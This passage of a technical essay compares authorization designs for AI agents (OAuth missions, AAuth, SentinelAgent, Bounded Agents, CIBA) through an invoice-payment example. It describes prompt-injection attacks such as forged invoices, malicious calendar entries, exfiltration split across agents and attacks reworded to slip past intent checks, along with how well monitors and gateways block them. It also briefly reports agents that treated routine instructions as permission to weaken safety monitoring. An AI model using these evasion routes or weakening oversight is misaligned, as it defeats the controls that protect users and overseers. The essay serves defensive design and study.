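2. The server works out which permissions the task needs.
3. Ana logs in, reads those permissions and approves them.
4. The server stores the mission and computes one hash of the proposal and another of the permissions.
5. The assistant obtains tokens, each of which contains some or all of the permissions and a "mission" claim.
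6. The server issues further tokens only while the mission is active.

The proposal might look like this:

```
{
  "goal": "Pay the supplier invoices in Ana's mailbox.",
  "resources": ["https://mail.example", "https://payments.example"],
  "constraints": [
    "Pay no more than 500 EUR per invoice.",
    "Leave out disputed invoices."
  ],
  "expires_at": "2026-12-07T18:00:00Z",
  "controls": {"max_derivations": 20}
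}
```

The goal and constraints are ordinary sentences. The last field limits how many times the server may issue, renew or exchange tokens under this mission. The server must treat the whole proposal as untrusted input and reject any top-level field the draft does not define.

#### From the proposal to permissions

In step 2 the server writes permissions in the format of RFC 9396. One could allow payments of up to €500 each at the payment service, a limit the draft defines precisely enough for different companies to compare. Each permission also specifies whether the assistant may delegate it, how many hops it may travel and who may receive it. The assistant may not delegate a permission that lacks such a statement.

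Two of Ana's conditions are harder to enforce. The draft has no field for disputed invoices, so unless the payment service defines one, that condition exists only as text on the consent page. The core draft also has no running totals, so her €2,000 limit depends on an experimental companion draft that adds metering. McGuinness recommends that the server show people which limits it enforces, so that nobody consents to a limit that has no effect.

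The draft does not specify how the server turns sentences into permissions, so two servers may reach different results from the same proposal. McGuinness prefers that the client also propose exact permissions, which the server can narrow but not expand. Given the same proposal and policy version, such a server must always produce the same result. That consistency cannot be guaranteed when a server generates permissions from free text, perhaps with a language model.

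For step 3, McGuinness requires the server to show Ana the permissions as well as the goal, because the protocol does not guarantee that the permissions reflect the goal. A consent page that displayed only "Pay the supplier invoices" would not comply.

#### Two hashes and a reference

The two hashes in step 4 serve different readers. A payment service may need to verify permissions without seeing the task, while an auditor may need to confirm what the task was. Both hashes cover the server's address, which prevents anyone from passing off a record from one server as another's. McGuinness acknowledges that neither hash proves that Ana understood the page or that it was accurate.

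The "mission" claim in each token contains an identifier for the mission, the address of the server that holds it, and the hash of the permissions. It contains neither the goal, which stays on Ana's authorization server, nor the hash of the goal. The payment service can therefore link two payments to the same mission but cannot determine what the mission was for. It usually cannot recompute the permissions hash either, because the hash covers all the permissions and the token may contain only a few of them. In practice, the claim is a reference for people who investigate afterwards.

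The reference does stay constant along the chain. When the assistant delegates through token exchange, the new token still names Ana as the subject and the assistant as the approved client, and it adds the payments agent as the actor. The server ties the new token to the payments agent's key. In the draft's example, an accounting agent may read invoices and post ledger entries of up to $500, but it can delegate only the permission to read. A sub-agent's token therefore leaves out posting, even though the mission allows it.

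#### When the mission ends

If Ana cancels, the server refuses to issue, renew or exchange tokens under that mission. Tokens already in use keep working until they expire, which takes at most five minutes in the draft's examples. A service that cannot wait can check each token with the server, which will report that the mission is over. This rule is the draft's clearest practical gain, because RFC 8693 does not make new tokens depend on whether the original grant is still valid. An operator could adopt the draft for cancellation alone, even if the translation into permissions is poor.

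The gain is smaller between companies. A companion draft covers one crossing from Ana's trust domain to the payments company's, but McGuinness leaves longer chains of domains to future work. Ana's server also can't count the tokens that the other company's server issues independently.

McGuinness deliberately leaves out of the draft the question of whether an individual action serves the mission's purpose. The disputed €120 payment would go through under an active mission with matching hashes. In *What Runtime Enforcement Adds*, McGuinness describes a separate profile that makes the mission a required input whenever an agent attempts a consequential action, although the service's own policy still decides the outcome.

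### A server that judges each request

Kasselman and colleagues' draft, which describes an agent identity management system (AIMS), mentions an agent's mission but does not cover how to translate it into permissions. That keeps AIMS compatible with almost any way of recording tasks. A company that implements AIMS alone gets well-identified agents with valid tokens, but it still has to decide how to turn Ana's sentence into a scope.

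*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) avoids most of the translation. Hardt edited the 2012 OAuth standard, but AAuth is a new protocol in which each agent has its own signing key. The person chooses a "person server" to represent them. The agent describes its mission to that server in plain text, and the server and the person can question or edit the description. The server then fixes the approved text with a hash.

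In Hardt's example, a user asks an agent to plan a trip to Japan for two adults on a budget of about $5,000 and to propose an itinerary before booking. The agent requests tools for searching the web, booking flights and booking hotels. The approved mission lets the agent use only the search and reading tools without asking each time.

Suppose Ana's assistant worked this way. When it tried to use the payment service, the service would give it a signed description of the access required. The assistant would send this to Ana's person server with a written justification. The person server would compare the request with the mission and with a log of everything the assistant had asked for or reported. It could then approve the request, refuse it, or ask Ana or the assistant a question. The payment service would receive only the person server's address and the hash, and the protocol forbids it to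 fetch the text.

| | AIMS | OAuth Mission draft | AAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the task | Left open | Structured proposal | Plain-text description |
| Who turns it into permissions | Left open | Authorization server, once, before approval | Person server, request by request |
| What the service learns about the task | Nothing specified | A reference and a hash of the permissions | A reference and a hash of the text |
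| What happens when the task ends | Tokens expire or someone revokes them | The server issues no more tokens | The person server rejects requests under the mission |

AAuth can handle conditions that do not fit into a permission. "Propose an itinerary before booking" is a condition on the order of events, and a person server with a complete log could detect a booking request that arrives before any itinerary. It could also ask about disputed invoices, but it would need to find out which ones Ana had disputed.

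However, the judgement depends on what the agent tells the server. An assistant that takes the forged invoice as genuine will give a plausible reason for paying it. The agent also supplies the log of completed actions, sending each entry after the action, and need not wait for a reply. The server sees requests for tokens but not every use of them. With a token that lasts an hour, as in Hardt's example, an assistant could pay several invoices before the next review, unless the payment service required a new token for each one. Hardt also allows the decision-maker to be an AI, in which case a second model would be judging text that had already misled the first.

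AAuth's published design did not always include missions. McGuinness had argued that the protocol had no clear place for durable task authority, but withdrew the claim after a later draft added one (*AAuth Now Has a Mission Layer*). The design is still changing. In the July version an approved mission can never change, but Hardt's September revision of *AAuth Protocol* has a procedure for updating one. The protocol does not enforce the list of pre-approved tools, for reasons the revision explains, so the list restrains only agents that follow it.

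### Comparing a subtask with the original goal

A person server would have to decide repeatedly whether a request fits a goal. In *SentinelAgent*, Patil (2026) built and tested software that makes this decision whenever one agent delegates to another in a government system. The delegating agent describes the subtask, and a central service compares that description with the user's original goal in three stages.

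1. A filter rejects descriptions that contain suspicious words, such as "exfiltrate".
2. A small language model judges whether the subtask contradicts the goal. It does not follow instructions in the text, only classifies pairs of statements.
3. If the model reports a contradiction but the description contains an ordinary working verb such as "verify" or "calculate", and no suspicious words, the service lets the delegation through.

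Comparing every subtask with the original goal is a good choice because it prevents small changes in meaning at each hop from becoming the standard for later subtasks. The check adds little delay, since the model takes about 15 milliseconds. The third stage exists because the model tends to misclassify a change of topic as a contradiction, but an attacker can exploit this stage by describing the theft as a verification.

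Patil combined this intent check with two stricter ones. One blocks every call to a service not on a list derived from the agent's permissions, and the other blocks every type of output not on a similar list.

#### The test and its results

The test set has 516 scenarios, 150 of them attacks and 366 legitimate, from 13 areas of US federal work. Patil wrote both the defence and the test, and acknowledges designing each attack category so that one of the three checks could catch it.

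| Checks in use | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Intent check with an off-the-shelf model | 13.3% | 0% |
| Permitted calls | 86.7% | 0% |
| Permitted outputs | 13.3% | 0% |
| Permitted calls and outputs | 100% | 0% |
| All three | 100% | 0% |

The intent check caught 20 attacks (13.3%), the same number that Patil classes as detectable by keyword in the test set. Elsewhere, the off-the-shelf model alone caught only 1.7% of malicious delegations, so the word filter probably accounted for nearly all of these detections. The intent check caught no attacks that the other two checks missed. Patil sees its value in stopping some attacks earlier, before the service issues a token.

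Patil then trained the model further on 190 examples of government delegations. In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on most of the examples and tests it on the rest, it caught 88.3% of the malicious ones. The paper also reports 88.3% for the trained model on the 516 scenarios, but that rate is impossible with 150 attacks, because catching 132 would be 88.0% and catching 133 would be 88.7%. The figure appears to come from the 190 examples, so it isn't evidence of how the trained model performed on the larger test.

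The trained model alone wrongly flagged 12.3% of legitimate delegations. Patil reports a 0% false alarm rate for the whole system because the third stage overrules those alarms. But that stage can also overrule correct alarms, so the 88.3% detection rate and the 0% false alarm rate probably come from two different set-ups.

When Patil reworded attacks to sound harmless, the intent check missed 20 of 23. The other two checks blocked all 45 attacks in a separate set from what Patil calls an independent red team. Those attacks manipulated web addresses, request methods and output labels, so the results show little about how well the system judges purpose. Patil agrees that a test set from outside adversaries would provide stronger evidence.

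#### Descriptions with two meanings

Better training might improve these numbers, but some descriptions fit both an honest purpose and a harmful one. Patil lists eight, including "Cross-reference applicant data with external databases", which could describe fraud detection or unauthorized surveillance. The word filter flagged none of the eight, and the trained model gave a neutral verdict on six.

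Patil concludes that no fixed procedure can classify all such descriptions correctly unless people write them in a restricted formal language. Patil argues by analogy with Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can decide every question about what other programs do, but concedes that this is not a formal proof. The examples are persuasive without one, because the sentence doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two meanings apart.

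Ana's forged invoice is an even clearer case, because "Pay the €480 supplier invoice" matches her goal perfectly and the assistant would describe a genuine €480 invoice in the same words. Comparing texts can catch a payments agent that starts exporting her mailbox, but it can't detect a forged invoice when paying a supplier invoice fits her goal.

### Can anyone translate an instruction reliably?

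Some of the strongest criticism of missions comes from McGuinness, who wrote the OAuth draft. In an undated blog post written to attack the idea, McGuinness argues that OAuth is easy compared with turning language into permissions.

The instruction "Schedule a meeting with the engineering team" could require only a calendar entry and an email, or it could mean reading everyone's calendar, searching the staff directory, booking a room and recording the meeting in a customer database. Each interpretation requires different permissions, and a clear format for recording them doesn't help anyone choose between them. If a language model generates the list of permissions, the list may differ the next time, or a malicious document may cause the model to add a permission. McGuinness doubts that an ordinary user would notice the addition on a consent page.

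The July draft addresses part of this. It requires the server to show the permissions themselves, and a server that only narrows the client's proposal will give the same result every time. But that result can still be wrong, for instance if the assistant used the forged invoice to write its proposal.

Some of Ana's conditions would work well as rules if the right data existed. If the payment service kept a record of disputed invoices, her server could add a rule against paying them, and the €120 payment to Harbour Print would fail. Whether a payee is a supplier is harder to check, because the service would need a source outside the mailbox, such as her purchase orders.

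### Too much for one server

Under the Mission design, the authorization server interprets tasks, stores approvals and decides whether work may continue, in addition to issuing tokens. McGuinness expects three problems. If the server is slow or unavailable, agents stall. The team that runs it usually manages logins and can't see the business events that should end a mission, such as a cancelled order. An intruder could not only issue false tokens but also rewrite the record of what people had approved.

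In the post, McGuinness prefers a separate mission service. The authorization server would consult it before issuing a token, and job schedulers and other systems that never handle OAuth tokens could consult it too. A team that understands the work could then run the service. AAuth's person server is similarly separate, but it serves a person rather than a company's workflow.

Moving the record to a separate service would not make it less attractive to intruders, and the authorization server would depend on that service for every token. McGuinness admits that the new service would face the same translation problem. The case for separating the record from the authorization server is mainly organisational, so it is much stronger for a large company with many kinds of workflow than for Ana, who has one assistant and one server.

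The July draft is also lighter than the design criticized in the post. A mission has only three states (active, revoked and expired), and services can check tokens without contacting the server. The smallest version does little more than track whether a mission is still active, but McGuinness considers even that a real improvement for companies that already depend on OAuth.

### Tasks that nobody can describe in advance

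A mission works best when someone can state the task before it starts. But agents often revise their plans, and a three-step plan may grow to seven steps once the early steps turn up new facts. In McGuinness's example, an agent approved to use a calendar, email and customer records discovers a scheduling tool that also accesses stored documents. The agent must then stop or ask for a broader mission. If this happens often, developers will request broad missions from the start, and the limits will lose much of their value.

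The draft describes an open-ended task by conditions that apply to every item. Nobody can list a customer's invoices before the agent has found them, but a permission can restrict the agent to that customer, set a maximum amount and allow only named changes. This suits Ana, who approved the job before anyone had counted her invoices. It helps less with a research task, where even the services involved are unknown at the start.

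McGuinness takes the criticism further and suggests that the problem with such agents is more about controlling them while they run than about authorizing them. A malicious calendar entry can redirect an agent that then makes only permitted calls, so every action in the log is authorized but the combined result is something nobody wanted. Checking each action against the mission may catch some of these cases, but the check has to interpret the mission, and Patil's results give little reason to rely on that.

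For open-ended work, containing the agent should take priority over describing its task better. An agent that cannot send data outside the company will not leak it, even if it misinterprets its purpose. The OAuth draft does not provide this containment. McGuinness notes that its permissions cannot express a rule such as "may read secrets and may write documents, but may not write secrets into documents". A mission is still useful alongside containment because it gives operators one thing to cancel and auditors one identifier to search for.

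McGuinness also offers a more cautious alternative: giving agents hardly any lasting authority. Each step would get its own credential, and the agent would have to justify the next one. This makes agents slower and less independent, and it is impractical when no one is available to respond. McGuinness thinks it may still be right for finance, health care and irreversible actions. Ana's assistant would need a new credential for every invoice, and someone would have to look at the invoice before issuing the credential.

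## Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden result

If every invoice had its own credential, whoever issued the credentials could add up the amounts. Suppose instead that the assistant divides the invoices among three payments agents and gives each a token that lets it spend up to €2,000 in total. No token permits more than Ana's grant, so each passes the check against its parent, but together the three agents can spend €6,000.

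A service that checks actions one at a time can also miss a forbidden result that comes from combining them. For example, an agent with permission to read a confidential file and send mail can send the file to a stranger, because each step is permitted on its own.

### One budget and several spenders

An assistant can give two agents the same scope without widening it, because using a permission does not use it up. Spending money reduces what is left, so Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, treat limiting a scope and limiting a total as separate problems. Offline tokens mostly address scope. In Prakash's protocol, the verifier checks that a token's declared budget is not negative, and auditors receive a record of the actual cost only after the call.

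A shared count of what the agents have spent can still let them exceed a joint limit, because agents that work at the same time can all read the count before any of them updates it. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced this mistake with three agents that shared a cap of 60 thousandths of a cent on their language model spending. Each call cost 23 thousandths. Each agent checked the balance, made its call, and recorded the cost when the reply arrived. All three checks came before the first record, so the agents spent 69 thousandths of a cent.

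| How the agents shared the cap | Cap | Agents allowed to proceed | Trials over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One balance, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 30 of 30 |
| One balance, with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 30 |
| Three equal shares | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 30 |
| Three equal shares | 100 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 30 |

In the second version, an agent had to reserve an estimated 31 before its call, and the lock prevented other agents from accessing the balance during the reservation. Zhou and Zhang likewise require agents that share a purchase limit to check how much is left and reserve part of it in one indivisible step.

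The safe versions blocked useful work. Two calls would have cost only 46, but each had to reserve 31, and two reservations did not fit under the cap. When the cap was split into three equal shares of 20, no agent could reserve enough for even one call.

These trials show how the mistake works but do not measure how common it is, because the model ran at a setting that made the repetitions nearly identical. Khan also classifies 11 of 110 catalogued reports from public agent projects as this kind of delegation, although a second rater agreed only moderately with the categories.

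Khan's remedy is a budget in the programming language Rust that a program can split but not copy, so the faulty version with a shared balance fails to compile. This protects developers from their own mistakes inside one program, but it does not cover a payments agent that another company runs.

In Ana's case, the payment service can count all three agents' payments against her one grant, since they already have to contact it to pay. It only has to process the payments one at a time.

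### When a reply goes missing

Even a correct count of payments can fail to enforce a limit if a payment's outcome is unknown. Zhu and Wang describe a grant for two payments, divided between agents A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. The controlling program assumes A has failed and returns A's share to the budget, and B spends it. Then A's original payment goes through, so three payments are made under a grant for two.

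Waiting longer before returning the money would not solve this, because a slow payment and a failed one look the same from outside. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the money charged to the budget until the payment service proves what happened. Every cent is always in exactly one of six places:

```
available + in transit + reserved + quarantined
          + committed + forfeited = issued
```

Money is in transit while it moves from one agent to another. An agent reserves money before it sends a request, and the money goes into quarantine once the request may have reached the service. If the payment succeeds, the money becomes committed. The quarantined money becomes available again only if the service proves that the payment did not happen and that it will refuse the old request if it arrives late. If nobody can establish the outcome, the operator can write the money off as forfeited.

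This rule prevents overspending but can block money permanently. If the reply to a €480 payment never arrives and the service cannot report on it, Ana's agents have €480 less to spend, even if no supplier was paid. The proofs also assume that every payment passes through a gateway that recognises repeated requests. Zhu and Wang checked the design with model-checking software and by deliberately crashing two processes, but not in a working payment system.

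Agents make repeated requests harder to recognise. An ordinary program retries a request with the same identifier, so the service can ignore the duplicate. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing the arguments, splitting the request or choosing another tool. If Ana's payments agent retries a €480 payment as two payments of €240, the service may treat both as new payments.

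### The cost of a shared count for offline tokens

Suppose Ana's agents pay through two services that can each verify a token offline, without contacting anyone. Neither can tell from the token how much the other has paid. Zhu and Wang prove that better token design cannot solve this problem.

In the proof, €500 is left in the budget and two services have lost contact with each other. If only one of them receives a request for €500, it should approve the request. If both receive one, neither can tell that the other has too, so both approve and Ana pays €1,000. Therefore, no protocol can let each service spend the remaining €500 while they are out of contact and also guarantee that total spending stays within the budget.

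One solution is to contact a shared counter before every payment, but payments then stop when the counter is unreachable, which removes much of the benefit of offline tokens. The other is to divide the money in advance, which keeps each service independent but leaves some money with agents that don't need it. If three agents each get a third of €2,000, an agent with two invoices of €400 has to refuse the second, even if the other two agents have only €300 of invoices between them.

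Zhu and Wang's protocol lets agents transfer unspent shares while they are in contact. An agent that has used up its share and lost contact must refuse further payments. If two agents hold claims on the same €500, a third agent that receives and combines both claims still has only €500 to spend.

A shared counter is thus easy to run if all of Ana's payments go through one service, but harder if her agents spend through several services or have to work offline.

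### Reading and then sending

Counting does not protect the confidential file, because an agent can leak it with one reading and one message. Surapani and colleagues use this case to argue that an enforcement point should consider earlier steps as well as the current call. They also describe a leak that needs no single confidential source. An assistant that combines a person's calendar, location, email and contacts may infer a relationship that does not appear in any of them. They list how to limit such combinations among the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

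Splitting the permissions between agents may not prevent the leak. Suppose one of Ana's agents can read her mail but not send any, while another can send mail but not read it. Each has less authority than the assistant that engaged them. But the agents exchange text, so the first can pass a private message to the second, which can send it out. A rule against combining these two permissions therefore has to cover the whole chain.

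### The Bounded Agents model

*Bounded Agents*, which the independent researcher Xabier Muruaga published in August 2026, proposes such a rule. A gateway outside the model keeps a record of the session, from the user's request through every agent in the chain, and checks each tool call against that record. The agents cannot edit or reset it.

Each agent has a scope with four parts:

```
S = (R, A, D, X)
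```

R is the set of resources it may use, A the types of action, D the classes of data, and X the pairs of action types that may not both occur in the session. When an agent delegates, the gateway combines its scope with the scope for the receiving agent's role:

```
S1 ⊓ S2 = (R1 ∩ R2, A1 ∩ A2, D1 ∩ D2, X1 ∪ X2)
```

The receiving agent gets only the resources, actions and data classes that appear in both scopes, but it gets the prohibitions from either. Permissions can therefore only shrink along the chain, and prohibitions can only accumulate. For Ana's payments agent, the result might look like this:

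| Part | Assistant | Payments role | Payments agent's scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Mailbox, payment service | Payment service, currency service | Payment service |
| Actions | Read, pay, send outside | Read, pay, convert | Read, pay |
| Data classes | Invoices, private mail | Invoices | Invoices |
| Prohibited pairs | Read and send outside | Pay and change payee | Both pairs |

The gateway records which types of action have occurred. Once an agent has read something, the gateway blocks any request to send data outside. An attacker could get around this rule by first copying the data into a shared document and then retrieving it through a colleague's account. Muruaga therefore also allows prohibitions on longer ordered sequences, such as reading, writing and then sending internally.

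The gateway also checks, among other things, the agent's identity and whether the audit log is working, and it requires human approval for actions with a high impact score. An intent check compares each action with a list of resources and actions that whoever starts the session declares in advance. The list can only restrict the agent's scope, though it may exempt a task from a prohibited pair.

Ana would need such an exemption because her assistant's job is to read invoices and then pay them. Prohibiting that pair of actions would block payment of the genuine invoices along with the forged one. With the exemption, the forged €480 invoice passes this check again.

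#### Budgets that agents inherit

Muruaga's budget sets six ceilings: chain length, total potential damage, number of irreversible effects, data sensitivity, mixing of domains, and computing use. None limits spending in euros, so Ana's €2,000 would need an additional ceiling, although the one on irreversible effects could limit the number of payments. A ceiling can never rise along the chain, and what an agent has already used counts against the budget of the agent below it.

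For potential damage, the operator gives each resource a score between 0 and 1. By default, the number of people or systems affected and the difficulty of undoing the action count for 40% each, and sensitivity for 20%. In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40 and an email to an outsider 0.78. An agent's "blast radius" is the set of resources in its scope that it can still afford:

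```
BR(p) = R(S(p)) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ ceiling(p) − consumed(p)}
```

Suppose the assistant has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.14 of it to change one calendar entry. It has 0.86 left, enough for an outside email. The next agent's default ceiling is 70% of the assistant's, or 0.7. That agent also inherits the 0.14 already used, so it has 0.56 left, which is enough for the team document but not for the email.

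#### The two theorems

The first theorem, Blast Radius Monotonicity, is that an agent's blast radius never contains a resource outside the blast radius of the agent above it. It assumes that scopes narrow at each hop, that agents inherit consumption, and that a resource has the same score throughout the chain. Under these assumptions, the lower agent has no additional resources, its ceiling is no higher, and its consumption is no lower, so it cannot access any resource that the agent above it cannot.

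This theorem applies to a single line of agents, so it does not solve the problem of the three payments agents. If the assistant in the example engages three agents, each with 0.56 left, all three could edit a team document. Together they would use 1.20, which exceeds the assistant's original ceiling, even though the theorem holds for each of them. Preventing this requires a single count of what all three use.

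Composition Soundness, the second theorem, says that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome. It has three main assumptions:

- Every forbidden outcome requires some particular pair of action types, and the list of prohibited pairs contains at least one such pair for each outcome.
- The gateway decides on requests one at a time. Otherwise one agent could read while another sent, and neither action would be in the record when the gateway checked the other.
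- The list does not change during the session, and neither do any exemptions.

Under these assumptions, the gateway always refuses the second action of the pair. Nearly all the difficulty is in writing a complete list of pairs. Someone also has to assign every tool to the right type of action, since a tool that sends data out but is labelled "write" isn't caught by a rule about sending. Exempting a pair takes it off the list, so the gateway no longer prevents an outcome that depends on that pair unless another rule covers it.

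### How well the rules worked

Muruaga tested the model on three public benchmarks. InjecAgent uses hostile text to try to make an agent call an attacker's tool, and Agent Security Bench (ASB) does something similar with 400 attack tools. These two tests didn't require running a language model because they checked only whether the gateway would block the attacker's call after the earlier calls.

AgentDojo simulates office work, banking, travel booking and the messaging service Slack. In these simulations, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate call, as if the attacker had already taken control of the model. This is a sensible way to test a gateway, because the model's own resistance to an attack cannot improve the gateway's result.

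| Benchmark and type of attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, data theft, one prohibited pair missing | 100% | 39.9% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| ASB, disruptive attacks | 100% | 0% |
| ASB, stealthy attacks | 100% | 30.0% |
| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
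| AgentDojo, manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The second row shows how much depends on a complete list. InjecAgent needed only eight prohibited pairs, and removing one of them let through about two-fifths of the data theft. The stealthy attacks that succeeded in ASB used two kinds of data-export tool that the benchmark's classifier had labelled as writing tools. An existing rule would have blocked these attacks if the tools had been labelled correctly.

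Rules about combinations of actions cannot stop an attack that needs only one permitted action. Such attacks account for most of the direct harm that remained in InjecAgent. Stopping them requires checking details such as the payee and the amount.

The reductions in destruction and manipulation came mainly from the intent check. It works well when the attack differs in kind from the user's task, such as deleting a file when the task only requires reading, but poorly when the two are similar. In the office tests, 30% of attempts to plant a calendar event still succeeded. Across AgentDojo, 18 attacks succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker used a type of action that the task also required, and the other four deleted files because no rule prohibited reading and then deleting. The intent check has the same weakness as the comparison of subtasks with goals in Patil's tests, although it uses declared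 lists instead of a model's judgement.

The results are probably better than a new system would achieve, because Muruaga wrote the rules for each benchmark and corrected faulty or unworkable ones before the final runs. All 23 attacks designed with full knowledge of the model turned out as it predicted, but Muruaga designed those too.

#### Lost work and delay

The gateway also blocked legitimate work. Across 949 task-attack combinations, the agent's task completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved the actions that failed only for lack of approval. Without approvals, the rate fell most in banking, from 68.8% to 50.0%. In travel, it fell by only 4.0 points, and allowing approvals eliminated that drop.

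Muruaga also ran Progent, which checks each tool call and its arguments against written rules. With manual rules, Progent too reduced successful attacks to 0% in the domains available for comparison, and agents completed more of their tasks, by 1.6 points on average. This benchmark therefore gives little reason to prefer prohibiting pairs of actions over writing careful rules for individual calls. Prohibited pairs seem more useful where both actions have to remain available for separate tasks.

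Speed is unlikely to be a problem on one machine. A complete check took 0.05 milliseconds at the median and 0.24 at the 99th percentile on an idle, laptop-class processor. These times exclude the network, the model and writing to an external log. The test ran one request at a time, so it did not measure how long agents would wait if many shared a gateway that must decide on requests in order.

#### One agent in the benchmarks

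InjecAgent, ASB and AgentDojo each test one agent with a set of tools. In AgentDojo, for instance, the attacker's call goes into the same agent's sequence of actions. The results are evidence that rules about a session's history can stop harmful combinations, with or without delegation. They do not show whether the rules still work after a handover between agents.

The evidence for delegation consists of the first theorem and 99 scenarios that Muruaga constructed, with chains of two to eight hops. The gateway gave the expected answer in all 99, permitting 23 and refusing 76. Some scenarios spread a prohibited combination over several agents, so the results show that the software implements its rules across hops. But no language model chose what to delegate, and all the agents used the same gateway. In Ana's case, the payments company would have to send its agents' calls through her gateway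 or share its records with the gateway.

### Following the data

Prohibiting a pair of actions to protect a file can also block harmless actions. If an agent may not send email after reading the payroll file, for example, it can't email a lunch invitation either. The alternative is to track the payroll data and refuse only messages that contain it or information derived from it.

Zhou and Zhang describe several systems that do this. One, CaMeL, separates planning from data processing. It runs the plan in an interpreter that records where each value came from and checks that record before every tool call. A version for several agents passes data from tools and trusted instructions through separate channels, so the data does not enter the receiving agent's instructions.

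Tracking could permit the lunch invitation and still stop the payroll, but only if every component preserves the labels. Zhou and Zhang stress that coverage depends on sources and restrictions remaining identifiable at each boundary. A payments company that accepts only plain text would lose the labels. Prohibiting pairs of actions requires less cooperation, because the gateway only has to recognise each action's type.

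### Attacks spread over several sessions

Muruaga's gateway starts a new record for each session, so an attacker can make an agent read a confidential file in one session, save the contents in its memory or in a document, and send them out in the next. The gateway permitted this attack in Muruaga's tests, as expected, and *Bounded Agents* lists it as a limitation.

Budgets have the same weakness if they reset with each session. An assistant that starts the invoice job twice could spend up to €2,000 each time. Carrying the total over from one session to the next prevents this.

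A list of past actions is harder to carry over. If the gateway kept a permanent record that an agent had read something, the agent could never send mail outside again. A useful long-term record would have to track particular data instead of types of action. Muruaga leaves this to future work, while Zhou and Zhang mention a system, GAAP, that keeps a history of disclosures across tasks.

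## Asking for approval outside the agent chain

A record of past actions does not stop the forged €480 invoice from being paid, because paying it takes only one permitted action. Ana might stop the payment if she were asked to approve it first, since she can check the account with the supplier. But neither the request nor her answer can rely on agents that the invoice has already misled.

### A "yes" relayed by an agent

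Suppose the forger used the name of Northside Paper, which Ana already pays. The payments agent has instructions to get approval for anything over €400, so it asks the assistant. The assistant tells Ana in their chat that Northside Paper has sent another invoice, for €480, and asks whether to pay it. Ana says yes, and the assistant tells the payments agent that she approved.

Ana's answer is weak evidence that she wanted this payment. The assistant wrote the question and left out the new account number, the one detail that might have warned her. It could also have asked her about one payment and then requested a different one. The payments agent can't tell whether she answered, because it has only the assistant's report.

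Even without malice, the assistant might ask her about one invoice and treat her answer as applying to three more. In October 2026, OpenAI described cases where its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

A prompt that tells the agent to ask first is not an enforcement point either, so *Bounded Agents* does not count it as an approval gate. Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, add that a confirmation given inside an agent's own software is often not visible to the service that carries out the action. A payment service then cannot distinguish a payment that Ana approved in a chat from one she never heard of.

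For these reasons, Kasselman and colleagues forbid agents in their AIMS model to treat a local confirmation alone as sufficient authorization. An agent may still pause and ask its user, but it must then use the answer to obtain a grant from the authorization server, which makes the final decision.

### What a separate channel has to provide

An approval channel outside the chain must show Ana the payment itself, including the account number, instead of an agent's summary. Her answer must go straight to the authorization server or the enforcement point. The approval must work only once and only for that payment, or an agent could use her approval of €480 for something else.

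*Bounded Agents* describes a gateway that enforces the last requirement. Each approval is a token containing a hash of the action type, the target and the parameters. When the agent makes its call, the gateway recomputes the hash from the actual call. If the approval was for a payment of €480, a call to pay €4,800 produces a different hash, and the gateway refuses it.

The token also expires, belongs to one session and has a counter of remaining uses. The gateway lowers that counter in one indivisible step, so two agents that present the token at the same moment cannot both succeed. In Muruaga's tests, the gateway refused tokens that were reused with different parameters, had expired, had no uses left or came from another session. Checking a valid token added about 0.01 milliseconds.

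The hash ties the payment to what the approval service recorded, but not to what Ana saw. If her screen showed only "Northside Paper, €480" while the hash also covered the forger's account number, she would have approved that account without knowing it. The screen therefore has to use the same data as the hash and show every detail that could change her decision.

### Backchannel authentication for a €480 payment

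Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets an application request approval that the user gives on a separate device, often a phone. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines it for cases where the user is not in a browser that the application can redirect. The OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API* has a CIBA profile for financial services, and gives the example of a person authorizing a payment at a shop or fuel station terminal.

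For Ana's €480 payment, it would work like this.

1. The assistant authenticates itself to Ana's authorization server and sends a request. The request names the permission it wants and contains exactly one hint about who should approve, such as Ana's email address.
2. The server checks the request and returns a random identifier for it, along with a time limit. In the standard's example, the limit is 120 seconds.
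3. The server contacts Ana through a channel it chooses, such as an app on her phone. She logs in there and approves or refuses.
4. The assistant waits for the result. Depending on its registration, it asks the server at intervals (poll), receives a notice that the result is ready (ping), or receives the tokens directly (push).
5. If Ana approves, the server issues an access token. In poll and ping modes the assistant exchanges the identifier for the token, and the identifier then stops working. If she refuses or the time runs out, it gets no token.
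6. The assistant presents the token to the payment service.

The assistant cannot invent Ana's answer, because she gives it to the authorization server. But she may not see the right question, because the core standard has no field for an amount or a payee. It does have an optional "binding message", which the client writes to help the user match two screens. If the chat and the phone both show the code K7P2, Ana knows that they concern the same request. If a developer used the message for "Pay Northside Paper €480" instead, Ana would just be seeing the assistant's summary again.

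The standard permits extra parameters, so a developer could add the structured payment details from RFC 9396. The assistant would still fill them in, but the server could show Ana the same details that the payment service enforces. If the assistant described the payment falsely, any token it received would not work for the payment it intended to make.

One approval under CIBA could also cover several payments unless the payment service keeps count. The assistant can redeem the identifier only once, but the core standard doesn't limit the resulting token to one use. In the standard's example, the access token lasts 120 seconds and comes with a refresh token.

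A CIBA server can guard against unwanted requests by requiring a user code, a secret that the client must ask the user for each time and must not store. This prevents someone who knows only Ana's email address from filling her phone with requests. The code suits an agent badly, because Ana would have to type it into the software whose requests she is supposed to be checking.

### Letting the service ask

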